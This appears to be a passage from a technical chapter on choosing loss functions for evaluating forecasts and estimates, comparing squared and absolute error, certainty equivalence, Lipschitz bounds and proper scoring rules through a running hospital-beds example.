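Granger and Machina propose location-dependent loss functions, in which the loss depends on the level of the quantity as well as on the size of the error. Examples are the loss from the logarithmic utility and Coleman's formula from the previous section when its exponent $q$ is not zero. Granger had mentioned in 1999 that costs might depend on the level of the variable or on the state of the economy, but he left this out for convenience. Lee (2007), in *Loss Functions in Time Series Forecasting*, treats a loss that depends only on the error as a special case. *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* considers a simple alternative, which is to square the error in the logarithm. For small errors this is close to squaring the percentage error, so it suits a user for whom a 10 per cent error matters equally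 at every level.

### Why the ranking may still be right

The best reply to Granger and Machina is that someone choosing between two methods needs only to know which has the lower loss. MSE can get the order right while getting the sizes wrong. If the loss is $c(y)(x - y)^2$, the average loss over a set of cases is

$$\text{average loss} = \bar{c} \times \text{MSE} + \text{cov}\left(c, (x - y)^2\right)$$

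where $\bar{c}$ is the average coefficient and the covariance measures whether a method's large errors tend to fall where the coefficient is high. If the covariance is zero for both methods, MSE ranks them correctly however much the coefficient varies. More generally, MSE can only mislead when the methods differ in where they make their large errors.

In the bed data, the coefficient varies from week to week, averaging 0.0228 under the approximate loss from the logarithmic utility. Method A's squared error is the same every week, so its covariance with the coefficient is zero and its average loss is 0.0228 × 4, or 0.091. For method B, the average coefficient times MSE is 0.292, but the covariance is −0.164 because its only error falls in the week with the lowest coefficient, so its average loss is 0.128. A is still better, but by much less than a comparison of their MSEs would imply.

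A cruder check uses only the ratio $r$ of the largest coefficient to the smallest, rather than the coefficient in each case. If one method's MSE is more than $r$ times the other's, the method with the lower MSE must also have the lower average loss. Here $r$ is 5 and the MSEs differ by a factor of only 3.2, so the check is inconclusive, although the method with the lower MSE does have the lower average loss.

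Some evidence suggests that replacing squared error with the true loss often gains little. In *Loss Functions for Predicted Click-Through Rates in Auctions for Online Advertising*, Hummel and McAfee (2017) derived the economic loss from mispredicting how often people will click on an advertisement. Unlike squared error, this loss is significant for small mistakes and only slightly larger for large ones. They found that using it can make the auctions more efficient when the prediction model is misspecified, but that the gain is likely to be small. This is encouraging for users of MSE, but it covers only one market. The evidence from Fildes and Makridakis in the previous section points the same way, but their data mixed series on very different scales, where the coefficient matters a great deal to anyone who cares about percentage errors.

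The ranking can also reverse, even when the decision is smooth. Suppose a manager with the logarithmic utility cares about the benefit per bed needed instead of the total benefit, and so divides each week's utility by $y$. This rescales the utility within each week, so the best actions stay the same. But the average losses are now 0.0054 for A and 0.0029 for B, so B is the better method. Two managers who would staff the same number of beds on any given estimate can therefore disagree about which method is better. An analyst can check for this by plotting each method's squared errors against the true values. If one method makes its large errors mostly at high values and the other at low values, the comparison may need weights that reflect the stakes in each case (covered in a later section).

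A user who cares mainly about bad outcomes may also disagree with MSE. Over repeated samples, the MSE of an estimator is its squared bias plus its variance, with equal weight on each. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) derives a similar formula for the regret from decision rules learned from data, using a criterion that concentrates on the worst losses. Close to the best action, regret is about

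$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(Q''\,\text{bias}^2 + A\,\text{variance}\right)$$

Here the bias and variance are those of the chosen action, and $Q''$ is the curvature of the criterion at its optimum. The coefficient $A$ is at least $Q''$ and usually larger. When it is larger, such a user would prefer the rule with more bias and less variance if two rules had the same mean squared distance from the best action.

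### When the mean is enough

Someone who is uncertain about $y$ should in principle use its whole probability distribution instead of a single estimate. With the quadratic utility, the mean alone is enough:

$$E\left[Ya - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2\right] = E[Y]\,a - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2$$

The best action is $a = E[Y]$, the same as if the person knew for certain that the quantity equalled its mean. Greater uncertainty lowers the person's expected utility compared with knowing the truth, but it does not change the best action. Economists call this certainty equivalence.

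Herbert Simon established the result in 1956 for decisions that extend over time. Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957) studied a policymaker who chooses a strategy for several periods, with each action depending on the information available by then. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* explains that their result lets the decision-maker first work out the best actions as if the future were known, then replace the unknown future values with forecasts. The result requires a quadratic objective and a system that responds linearly to actions and shocks. In QuantEcon's numerical example, raising the standard deviation of the shocks from 0 to 3 leaves the decision rule unchanged, while the expected loss grows with the variance.

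This procedure uses the forecasts with the lowest mean squared error, which can be produced without knowing the decision-maker's preferences. A central bank's forecasters can minimise MSE without knowing how much its governors care about inflation relative to unemployment. This is a much stronger reason to use MSE than convenience, but it applies only to problems with the right structure. Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, show that a similar split between forecasting and deciding holds when the decision-maker distrusts the model and wants a rule robust to its mistakes. The distrust affects only the forecasting part, so the forecaster has to allow for it.

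Quadratic utility is sufficient, but not necessary, for acting on the mean to be optimal. The expected value of $Y \ln a - a$ also depends on the distribution only through $E[Y]$, and a later section describes the wider class of losses for which the mean is the best estimate to report. With other utilities, acting on the mean can lead to poor decisions. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* give an example where the only actions are −1 and +1. Suppose the loss is the distance between the action and the outcome, and the outcome is −1 with probability 0.99 and 99 with probability 0.01. The mean is zero, which is equally far from both actions, so a person who looks only at the mean may well choose +1. The expected loss is then 2.96, compared with 1 for choosing −1.

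Certainty equivalence can also fail when the loss is quadratic in the outcome, if the strength of the action's effect is uncertain. William Brainard studied this problem in 1967. Suppose a government wants to raise output by 10 units, and each unit of spending raises it by an uncertain amount with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The loss is the square of the miss. If the government acts on the mean, it spends 10 and has an expected loss of 25, all from uncertainty about the effect. Spending 8 would miss the target by 2 on average but make output less variable, for an expected loss of 4 + 16 = 20, the lowest possible. The uncertain effect multiplies the action, so the curvature $U_{aa}$ depends on it, and the government needs to know the effect's standard deviation as well as its mean.

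Kitagawa and Martinalli find that this matters for interest-rate policy, where researchers usually estimate how the economy responds to a policy and then treat the estimates as true. In a large-sample approximation, a rule that shrinks the estimates has lower expected loss whatever the true responses are. In simulations calibrated to US monetary policy, they also compared the usual practice with a Bayesian rule that accounts for uncertainty about the responses. The Bayesian rule had lower expected loss for at least 95 per cent of the parameter values they tried. Median expected regret under the usual practice was almost eight times that under the Bayesian rule when policy took the public by surprise each period, and three times when the central bank announced its plans in advance. So an inference method that estimates how well an action works should also report how uncertain the estimate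 is, even if the decision-maker's loss is exactly quadratic.

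## Absolute error for costs proportional to the mistake

The argument for squared error relies on a rounded peak, where the first small step away from the best action loses almost nothing. Some decisions have a sharp peak instead. Suppose that the hospital staffs $a$ beds at a cost of $w$ each, and that every patient who gets a bed is worth $b$, which is more than $w$. Its utility is

$$U(a, y) = b \min(a, y) - wa$$

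The best action is to staff exactly as many beds as the hospital needs. One bed too many wastes $w$. One bed too few loses the benefit $b$ but saves the cost $w$, for a net loss of $b - w$. If $b$ is exactly twice $w$, a surplus bed and a missing bed both lose $w$, so the decision loss is

$$L(x, y) = w\,|x - y|$$

Average decision loss is then exactly $w$ times MAE. With $w = 300$ and $b = 600$, the average loss in the bed data is 600 a week for method A and 480 for method B. The hospital should prefer B, although A was better under both the quadratic and the logarithmic utility. B loses 2,400 in a single week from its shortfall of eight beds, which is less than the 3,000 A loses from five errors of two beds each.

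This case requires the eighth missing bed to cost the same as the first. That is plausible if the hospital can send any number of patients to a neighbour for a fixed fee each, but not if the neighbour has only three free beds. The cost per bed must also be the same in quiet and busy weeks, and the same for a surplus as for a shortage. A later section deals with unequal costs.

### A guarantee that needs little information

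Absolute error is also useful to someone who knows much less about the decision. Suppose that, with the action held fixed, changing the true value by one unit never changes utility by more than some number $L$:

$$|U(a, y) - U(a, y')| \le L\,|y - y'| \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. (A plain $L$ is this constant, while $L(x, y)$ is still the decision loss.) The decision loss from acting on $x$ is then at most $2L$ times the absolute error. The proof has three steps:

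1. Take the action that is best at the truth, $a^*(y)$. If the true value were $x$ instead of $y$, the utility of this action would change by at most $L|x - y|$, so $U(a^*(y), y) \le U(a^*(y), x) + L|x - y|$.
2. At $x$, no action is better than $a^*(x)$, so $U(a^*(y), x) \le U(a^*(x), x)$.
3. Moving back from $x$ to $y$ changes the utility of $a^*(x)$ by at most $L|x - y|$, so $U(a^*(x), x) \le U(a^*(x), y) + L|x - y|$.

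Chaining the three inequalities and subtracting $U(a^*(x), y)$ from both sides gives

$$L(x, y) \le 2L\,|x - y|$$

The mean decision loss across cases is at most $2L$ times the MAE. The proof does not use curvature, and the actions can be staffing levels, a yes-or-no choice or a list of suppliers.

Suppose the hospital that can only open or close a spare ward gets utility 0 from keeping it shut and $0.6(y - 45)$ from opening it, so that opening has utility 3 when the hospital needs 50 beds, as in the first section. Each additional patient raises the utility of opening by 0.6 and doesn't change the utility of keeping the ward shut, so $L = 0.6$. For B's error of eight beds in week five, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 2 × 0.6 × 8 = 9.6, and the actual loss is 3.

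Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, prove a version of this result for problems with many linked choices, such as routing vehicles when travel times are uncertain. The total cost is a sum of decisions, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient. Here $L$ is the size of the largest possible decision, and the average length of the error vector replaces MAE.

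The guarantee also covers methods that produce a whole distribution, if the user maximises expected utility over it. The absolute error then becomes the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Practical bounds on the error of Bayesian posterior approximations* (2018) uses this distance to bound the errors in posterior means and standard deviations, but notes that it is hard to compute.

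A user can often give a rough value of $L$ without knowing the full utility function, because they only need to estimate the most that one more patient could matter, whatever the hospital had done. They can leave out any part that is the same for every action. If one more patient costs the hospital 100 in paperwork whether or not the ward is open, that 100 cancels when the user compares actions, so including it would only inflate $L$.

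The condition fails when utility jumps. For example, a millimetre of water can determine whether a dam overflows, so no finite $L$ exists. The same is true for Granger's traveller at the airport gate.

### A tighter bound for two actions

Suppose there are only two actions, and the difference between their utilities changes by at most $G$ per unit of the estimated quantity. An estimate can lead to the wrong action only if the cut-off lies between the estimate and the truth. The two actions are equally good at the cut-off, and the truth is no further from the cut-off than from the estimate, so the loss is at most $G\,|x - y|$. $G$ is at most $2L$, or at most $L$ if the utility of one action does not depend on the estimated quantity. For the ward, $G$ is 0.6, which halves the bound on the loss from B's error in week five to 4.8.

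The hospital can use this bound without knowing its cut-off. The table shows the bound for both methods, along with the actual average loss for the first section's two hospitals, whose cut-offs are 45 and 19 beds.

| Method | MAE | Most the average loss can be | Actual loss, cut-off 45 | Actual loss, cut-off 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.6 | 0 |

B has the lower limit on the loss, but the hospital with a cut-off of 45 has a lower loss with A, so a lower limit does not guarantee a lower loss.

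Whether a lower MAE even implies a lower worst case depends on whether the cut-off stays the same from week to week. If each week's cut-off could be anywhere, both limits can be reached, and a cautious user should choose B. But if one unknown cut-off applies to all five weeks, it can fall inside only one of A's errors, because they cover separate ranges of beds. A's average loss is then at most 0.24, but B's can still come arbitrarily close to 0.96, with a cut-off just above 42. MAE is therefore a better measure of the worst case for a method that serves many different decisions than for one that serves the same decision repeatedly.

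A recent use of the two-action bound is in deciding whether a language-model agent, which carries out tasks in several steps, should load a skill before it starts. A skill is a stored set of instructions. *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill's gain on a task as the agent's probability of success with the skill minus its probability without it. The paper's program predicts the gain and loads the skill if the prediction is above a threshold. The gain is itself the difference in success probability between the two actions, so $G = 1$ and the loss is at most the absolute error in the predicted gain. If the threshold is zero, a count of wrong choices would treat skipping a skill that would raise success from 50 to 51 per cent the same as skipping one that would raise it from 50 to 70 per cent, although the first mistake loses one percentage point and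 the second loses twenty.

Applying the bound to a new task requires knowing how large the error could be. Xu and colleagues predict the gain by averaging the observed gains on up to six similar past tasks, and derive a limit on the prediction error that holds with 95 per cent probability. With six past tasks, each run once with the skill and once without, random variation alone adds at least 1.109 to that limit. A gain cannot exceed 1, so the limit cannot certify any decision at a threshold of zero. Even so, across five benchmarks and three agents, choosing by predicted gain raised success by an average of 4.3 percentage points over loading skills at random at the same rate. Always loading the skill did slightly better, succeeding on 64.0 per cent of tasks against 63.1, but used more computation. The bound compares a method's choices with perfect ones, so it does not show whether the method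 beats a simple fixed rule.

Classification has an older version of the bound. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) cites a result for the rule that predicts yes whenever the estimated probability of yes is at least a half. The rule's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by at most twice the MAE of the estimated probabilities. The factor of two remains because the probability of yes affects how likely each prediction is to be right. If it rises by one percentage point, predicting yes becomes one point more likely to be right and predicting no becomes one point less likely.

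A medical result seems to improve on this bound. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (Foo and Chang, 2026) considers a clinician who replaces a detailed estimate of a patient's risk with a simpler score. It bounds the increase in expected loss by the average absolute difference between the two risks, multiplied by the cost of treating a healthy patient or the cost of missing a sick one, whichever is larger. The argument above would multiply by the sum of the two costs instead, because the difference in expected loss between treating and not treating changes by that sum as the risk goes from 0 to 1.

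The smaller constant gives a correct limit on actual harm if the simpler score is right on average among patients who receive the same score. Suppose both costs are 1, half the patients have a risk of 0.7, half have a risk of 0.3, and the score gives everyone 0.5. A clinician who treats nobody loses 0.4 on each high-risk patient and nothing on the others, for an average of 0.2. The average difference in risk is also 0.2, so the loss equals Foo and Chang's limit. But if every patient had a risk of 0.7 and the score still gave 0.5, the average loss would be 0.4, although the average difference would still be 0.2. An analyst who has not checked that the estimates are right on average should therefore use the sum of the costs.

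### How far below the bound the loss can be

All these results are upper bounds, and even a large error causes no loss if it leaves the action unchanged. Xu and colleagues state a general condition for this: the choice is correct if the true value is further from the threshold than the largest possible error.

Even when every estimate is wrong, the average loss can be far below the bound. Hu and colleagues give an example in which the user chooses a number between −1 and 1 to minimize its product with a coefficient, and the coefficients are spread evenly over the same range. The best choice is −1 when the coefficient is positive and 1 when it is negative. Suppose every estimate of the coefficient is 0.1 too low. MAE is then 0.1, and since $L = 1$, the bound on the average loss is 0.2. But the estimate has the wrong sign only when the true coefficient is between 0 and 0.1, which is one case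 in twenty. The loss in those cases averages 0.1, so the overall average is 0.005, a fortieth of the bound.

Halving the error in this example would halve the guarantee but quarter the actual loss, because half as many choices would be wrong and each wrong choice would lose half as much. In *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026) prove that the same quadratic pattern holds for a wide class of decisions with linear costs, provided that the true values are spread smoothly around the points where the best choice changes. In their tests on three sets of possible decisions, shaped like a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, the loss grew as the error to a power between 1.980 and 2.016, though the pattern weakened as errors became larger. So when errors are small, average decision loss may be closer to proportional to MSE than to MAE, even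 if each decision switches abruptly.

How quickly the loss falls depends on how many cases lie near the cut-off. Audibert and Tsybakov suppose that the share of cases with a true probability within $t$ of one half is at most $C t^\alpha$, for some constants $C$ and $\alpha$. If no estimate is off by more than $\delta$, they show that the average loss is at most $2C\delta^{1+\alpha}$. This limit shrinks with the square of $\delta$ when $\alpha = 1$, but only in proportion to $\delta$ when $\alpha = 0$, which allows any number of cases very close to the cut-off. An analyst who knows the cut-off can count the cases near it to see which situation is closer. If most patients have risks close to the treatment threshold, the guarantee based on MAE may not be so pessimistic.

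### Getting the guarantee from squared error

Published comparisons often give MSE but not MAE. The guarantee still applies, because MAE is never larger than RMSE. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, a conference abstract on ocean forecasts, gives the exact relation:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{variance of the absolute errors}$$

The average decision loss is at most $2L$ times MAE. MAE is at most RMSE, because the variance of the absolute error cannot be negative, so the average loss is also at most $2L$ times RMSE. If MSE is small, the average loss must therefore be small whatever the decision, as long as $L$ is not large.

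Method A's absolute error is two beds every week, so the variance of its absolute errors is zero and its MAE and RMSE both equal 2. Method B's absolute errors have a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 10.24, so its MSE is 1.6² + 10.24 = 12.8. For the ward with $L = 0.6$, the general guarantee bounds B's average loss at 1.92 using MAE and about 4.3 using RMSE. When both figures are available, MAE is the better choice for this purpose because it gives the tighter bound.

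MAE is a weaker guide to MSE than MSE is to MAE. Over $n$ cases, RMSE can be as much as $\sqrt{n}$ times MAE, which happens when one case accounts for all the error, as with B. With 10,000 cases, a method could have an MAE of 1 and an RMSE of 100. Someone with a quadratic utility would therefore learn little from a low MAE alone.

### An argument that does not mention utility

Diebold and Shin defend absolute error without choosing a utility function first. For every number $e$, let $F(e)$ be the share of errors that are at or below $e$. A perfect method makes no errors, so its curve is 0 to the left of zero and jumps to 1 at zero. Diebold and Shin propose to rank methods by the area between the two curves, which they call stochastic error distance:

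$$\int_{-\infty}^{0} F(e)\,de + \int_{0}^{\infty} \left(1 - F(e)\right)de = E|e|$$

The area always equals the expected absolute error, or MAE, because each error adds a strip as long as the error. In the bed data, one of B's five errors is −8 and the rest are zero, so B's curve is 0.2 too high from −8 to 0, and the area is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. Two of A's errors are −2 and three are +2, so the area for A is 0.4 × 2 on the left and 0.6 × 2 on the right, or 2 in total.

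Other losses weight parts of this area differently, as explained in the first section. Squared error weights them by $2|e|$, so B's weighted area is 0.2 × 8² = 12.8, which is its MSE. Diebold and Shin see no obvious reason to want that weighting.

Diebold and Shin are right that squared error needs a justification, but so does absolute error. A constant weight means that going from seven missing beds to eight costs as much as going from none to one. This fits the hospital with the fixed fee, but a hospital with the quadratic utility has good reason to use the weight $2|e|$. Diebold and Shin acknowledge that their criterion "ultimately embraces a particular loss function".

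In an earlier note, *Assessing Point Forecast Accuracy by Stochastic Loss Distance*, Diebold and Shin (2015) drew the same kind of curve for the loss from each error instead of the error itself. The area then equals the expected value of whatever loss the analyst chose, a result they call "clearly negative". For example, if the horizontal axis shows squared errors, the area is MSE. The argument leads to absolute error only because the axis is in beds, and choosing that axis already assumes that every bed matters equally.

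Measuring the gap between the curves differently also changes the result. The Cramér distance, which Diebold and Shin also discuss, squares the gap at each point before summing. It is 1.04 for A and 0.32 for B. A method that was two beds too high every week would have the same MAE as A but a Cramér distance of 2, nearly twice A's, because A's errors fall on both sides of zero. A decision-maker needs a reason based on costs to prefer the plain area to the Cramér distance.

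Gauss had raised the same issue in 1823. In Significance's *The shock of the mean* (2018), Stephen Portnoy quotes Gauss's remark that Laplace's use of absolute error was "no less arbitrary than mine". Gauss asked whether an error twice as large is only as bad as the smaller error made twice, or worse, and thought no mathematical proof could settle it. Portnoy replies that absolute error is more natural because it has the same unit as the measurements. He adds that modern computing has removed Gauss's practical objection, since linear programming makes it easy to fit equations by least absolute error.

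But RMSE is also measured in beds, and the unit does not determine what a missing bed costs. A manager who pays a fixed fee per transferred patient can answer Gauss's question, because two missing beds cost twice as much as one. For a manager who cannot answer it, the $2L$ bound is a better reason than the area between the curves to look at MAE, because the bound relies on a stated limit on how much each unit of error can matter.

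## Yes-or-no decisions with unknown cut-offs

When many people use a comparison of inference methods to make yes-or-no decisions, the $2L$ guarantee limits how much each of them can lose, but their average loss depends on which cut-offs are common. If the cut-offs are evenly spread, the average loss is proportional to MAE when every wrong decision causes the same loss, and to MSE when the loss from a wrong decision grows with the distance between the truth and the cut-off.

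### Averaging over evenly spread cut-offs

Let $\theta$ be a manager's cut-off. The manager acts if the estimate $x$ is above $\theta$, and acting is the better choice if the true value $y$ is above $\theta$. As before, the decision is wrong only when the cut-off lies between the estimate and the truth.

Suppose the cut-offs are spread evenly over a range of length $R$ that contains all the estimates and true values. If every wrong decision costs 1, the average loss is the share of cut-offs that lie between $x$ and $y$:

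$$\frac{1}{R}\int_{\min(x,y)}^{\max(x,y)} 1 \, d\theta = \frac{|x - y|}{R}$$

Now suppose that a wrong decision costs the distance from the truth to the cut-off. The cost rises steadily from zero for a cut-off at the truth to $|x - y|$ for a cut-off at the estimate, so the wrong decisions cost $|x - y|/2$ on average:

$$\frac{1}{R}\int_{\min(x,y)}^{\max(x,y)} |y - \theta| \, d\theta = \frac{(x - y)^2}{2R}$$

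$R$ is the same for every method, so it does not affect the ranking.

The second formula fits the spare ward from the earlier sections, where a wrong decision loses 0.6 for each bed between the need and the cut-off. The first formula would suit a manager who pays the same fine for any wrong decision.

Both results hold in the bed data. Suppose 60 managers use the same estimates for 60 different decisions, with cut-offs at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 59.5 beds.

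| Week | Beds needed | Cut-offs where A errs | Managers A misleads | Sum of distances, A | Cut-offs where B errs | Managers B misleads | Sum of distances, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 to 12 | 2 | 2 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 to 20 | 2 | 2 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 to 32 | 2 | 2 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 38 to 40 | 2 | 2 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 to 52 | 2 | 2 | 42 to 50 | 8 | 32 |
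| **Average** | | | **2** | **2** | | **1.6** | **6.4** |

The average number of misled managers equals MAE, and the average sum of distances equals half of MSE. Method B misleads fewer managers than A, but some of them badly. The manager with a cut-off of 42.5 beds keeps a ward shut when the need is 7.5 beds above the cut-off. No manager who uses A is wrong by more than 1.5 beds.

The same averages apply to a single manager if the analyst thinks every cut-off in the range is equally likely. Unlike the worst case in the previous section, the expected loss does not depend on whether one cut-off applies to all five weeks.

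### Staffing as a series of yes-or-no decisions

A hospital that hires nurses by the shift can be seen as making a separate decision about each bed. Staffing 40 beds means saying yes to the fortieth and no to the forty-first. Under the quadratic utility $ya - a^2/2$, when $\theta$ beds are staffed, staffing slightly more adds utility at a rate of $y - \theta$ per bed. A hospital that acts on $x$ makes the wrong decision about every bed between $x$ and $y$ and loses $|y - \theta|$ on each, so the total loss is half the squared error. Under the utility with a sharp peak, each surplus or missing bed reduces utility by $w$, so the total loss is $w|x - y|$.

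These are the same losses as in the two previous sections. Here the cut-offs are evenly spread because beds come one at a time, so the result needs no assumption about a population of users.

Under the logarithmic utility, an additional bed has a value of $(y - \theta)/\theta$. Dividing by $\theta$ made the loss from B's shortfall in the busiest week relatively small.

### The mixture theorems

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, show that a large class of losses can be built from yes-or-no decisions in this way. The building block is the elementary score, which is the decision loss from one yes-or-no decision with one cut-off. Leaving aside constant factors, the elementary scores for the two kinds of cost are

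$$S^{\text{flat}}_\theta(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \theta \text{ lies between } x \text{ and } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad S^{\text{dist}}_\theta(x, y) = \begin{cases} |y - \theta| & \text{if } \theta \text{ lies between } x \text{ and } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The theorems are about consistent loss functions. A loss is consistent for the mean if a forecaster who has a probability distribution in mind minimises the expected loss by reporting its mean. Squared error has this property, and absolute error has the matching property for the median, but so do many other losses. Under mild conditions, every loss that is consistent for the mean can be written as

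$$S(x, y) = \int S^{\text{dist}}_\theta(x, y)\, h(\theta)\, d\theta$$

for some weight $h(\theta)$ that is never negative. (The weight can also sit on single points, in which case a sum replaces the integral.) Every loss that is consistent for the median has the same form with $S^{\text{flat}}_\theta$ instead.

For the mean, most of the proof is one integration by parts. Leonard Savage had shown in 1971 that the consistent losses are those of the form $\phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y - x)$, where $\phi$ is a convex function. If $\phi$ is smooth, then

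$$\int_x^y (y - \theta)\,\phi''(\theta)\, d\theta = \phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y - x)$$

so the weight is $h = \phi''$. Squared error has $\phi(t) = t^2$ and a weight of 2 at every cut-off. The loss from the logarithmic utility has a weight of $1/\theta$, so it is also consistent for the mean, which is why acting on the mean was optimal for that utility too.

Ehm and colleagues illustrate the link between costs and forecasts with a bettor named Quinn. Suppose he can place a bet that gains 1 if an outcome exceeds $\theta$ and loses 1 if it does not. He should bet if the probability of exceeding $\theta$ is more than a half, that is, if the median is above $\theta$. A losing bet and a missed winning bet each cost him 1, so his regret is the flat score.

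Eve can pay $\theta$ for a share in a start-up's future profits, which will be worth $y$. Her expected gain is $E[Y] - \theta$, so she should invest if the mean is above $\theta$. If she invests wrongly, she loses $\theta - y$, and if she wrongly declines, she misses a gain of $y - \theta$. Taxing gains and losses at the same rate doesn't change this rule. But if the state takes half of any gain and gives no relief for losses, she should invest only if her expected gain before tax is more than twice her expected loss. She then needs an expectile, a generalization of the mean that weights gains and losses differently.

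Real costs may fall between Quinn's and Eve's. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, considers investments whose profits and losses are capped. With evenly spread cut-offs, these lead to the Huber loss, which is half the squared error for errors up to the cap and grows in a straight line beyond it. If a wrong decision can cost at most three beds' worth, the bed data give an average loss of 2 for A and 3.9 for B. With a cap of one bed, the methods tie at 1.5, and B is better with any lower cap. A manager choosing between MAE and MSE could therefore start by asking how much more a wrong decision costs when the outcome is far from the cut-off than when it is close.

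### Probabilities of yes-or-no events

Many estimates are probabilities of events that either happen ($y = 1$) or do not ($y = 0$). The MSE of these estimates is the Brier score. The natural loss from a wrong decision is the distance from $y$ to the cut-off.

Suppose a user can buy protection that costs $\theta$ and prevents a loss of 1 if the event happens. Protection is worth buying when the probability of the event is above $\theta$, which meteorologists call the cost-loss ratio. Buying it unnecessarily wastes $\theta$. Going without it when the event happens loses 1 but saves $\theta$, for a net loss of $1 - \theta$. Both losses equal $|y - \theta|$. Averaging over ratios spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives, for an estimated probability $p$,

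$$\int_0^p \theta\, d\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}p^2 \ \text{ if } y = 0 \qquad \int_p^1 (1 - \theta)\, d\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p)^2 \ \text{ if } y = 1$$

The Brier score is therefore twice the average decision loss. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states the result without the factor of 2. The factor should be there on the paper's scale of costs, but omitting it does not change any ranking.

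Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives an example in which the Brier score exactly equals the expected loss. A bet pays $2 if an event happens, and its price is drawn at random between $0 and $2. The cut-off is half the price, so every cut-off is equally likely, and $2 is always at stake.

Psychologists working on tests were among the first to find this structure. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966), Shuford, Albert and Massengill looked for scoring systems that would reward students for honestly stating how probable they thought each answer was. For questions with two possible answers, they found the condition such a system must satisfy and a way to generate endless examples. Statisticians now call these systems proper scoring rules. Flores and colleagues credit Shuford and his co-authors with the integral formula, and Mark Schervish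 with recognising, in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), that the formula averages over yes-or-no decisions with different cost ratios.

Schervish proved that every proper scoring rule has this form. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for smooth rules. Let $s_1(p)$ be the penalty for stating $p$ when the event happens, and $s_0(p)$ the penalty when it does not, with no penalty for certainty in the right answer. Someone who believes the probability is $t$ expects a penalty of $t\,s_1(p) + (1 - t)\,s_0(p)$. If honesty is best, the slope of this expression must be zero at $p = t$:

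$$t\,s_1'(t) + (1 - t)\,s_0'(t) = 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \frac{s_0'(t)}{t} = \frac{-s_1'(t)}{1 - t}$$

Call this common value $m(t)$. Then $s_0'(t) = t\,m(t)$ and $s_1'(t) = -(1 - t)\,m(t)$, and integrating gives the two integrals above with $m$ as the weight. The penalties are therefore the same as if the forecaster faced yes-or-no decisions with cut-offs distributed according to $m$. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that this interpretation also requires users to set their cut-offs optimally for their costs. It would not apply to the language models in an earlier section that answered almost every question regardless of the penalty for a mistake.

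Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. Levinstein imagines drawing a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. A person who gives each colour a probability of one third has a total absolute error of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. A person who gives each colour a probability of zero has a total of only 1, although those probabilities are absurd. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) interprets this defect in terms of decisions. When cost ratios are evenly spread, MAE is the expected loss of users who choose their cut-offs at random, regardless of their costs. The Brier score, which is the MSE for yes-or-no outcomes, is the expected loss of users who set their cut-offs from their costs. If the estimated probability is 70 per cent and the event happens, MAE is 0.3 and the Brier score is 0.09. Few users would want a metric that assumes they ignore their own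 costs, so analysts who compare probabilities with yes-or-no outcomes should prefer MSE to MAE.

*Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) shows that the same integral applies when the reference value is the true probability $\eta$, as in a simulation. A user whose cut-off $\theta$ lies between $\eta$ and the estimate $p$ loses $|\eta - \theta|$ in expectation, so the average loss over cut-offs spread evenly between 0 and 1 is $(p - \eta)^2/2$.

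### What the weights represent

Levinstein separates the weight on a cut-off into how likely a user is to face a decision with that cut-off and how much is at stake in it. For example, suppose Alice loses 2 if she carries an umbrella on a dry day and 3 if she goes without one in the rain. Her cut-off is a 2/5 probability of rain, and her stakes are the sum of the two losses, or 5. Another decision that is half as likely to arise but has stakes of 10 gets the same weight. The weight can therefore be even when some cut-offs are rarer than others, but only if the rarer ones have proportionally higher stakes, which would be a coincidence.

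Other proper scoring rules weight the cut-offs differently. The table shows how much weight three common ones give each cut-off, relative to their weight on a cut-off of 50 per cent.

| Scoring rule | Cut-off of 1% or 99% | Cut-off of 10% or 90% | Cut-off of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic loss | 25 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Spherical score | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1 |

*Learning Against Nature* interprets a loss's curvature at a given probability as the density of decisions with cut-offs near that probability. Logarithmic loss, whose curvature rises rapidly near 0 and 1, therefore suits someone who expects many decisions, or very important ones, about nearly certain events. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compares ways of combining several forecasters' probabilities and notes that the Brier score and logarithmic loss can rank these methods differently for this reason.

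### How much depends on even cut-offs

We seldom have reason to expect real cut-offs to be spread evenly. Levinstein points out that his decisions about rain, such as whether to cancel a picnic, mostly have cut-offs near 50 per cent, so the spherical score would be a better approximation for them. None of the three rules exactly fits decisions about a house fire. The difference between a 1 per cent and a 0.01 per cent chance of fire matters a great deal, because it affects how much insurance is worth buying, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million hardly matters.

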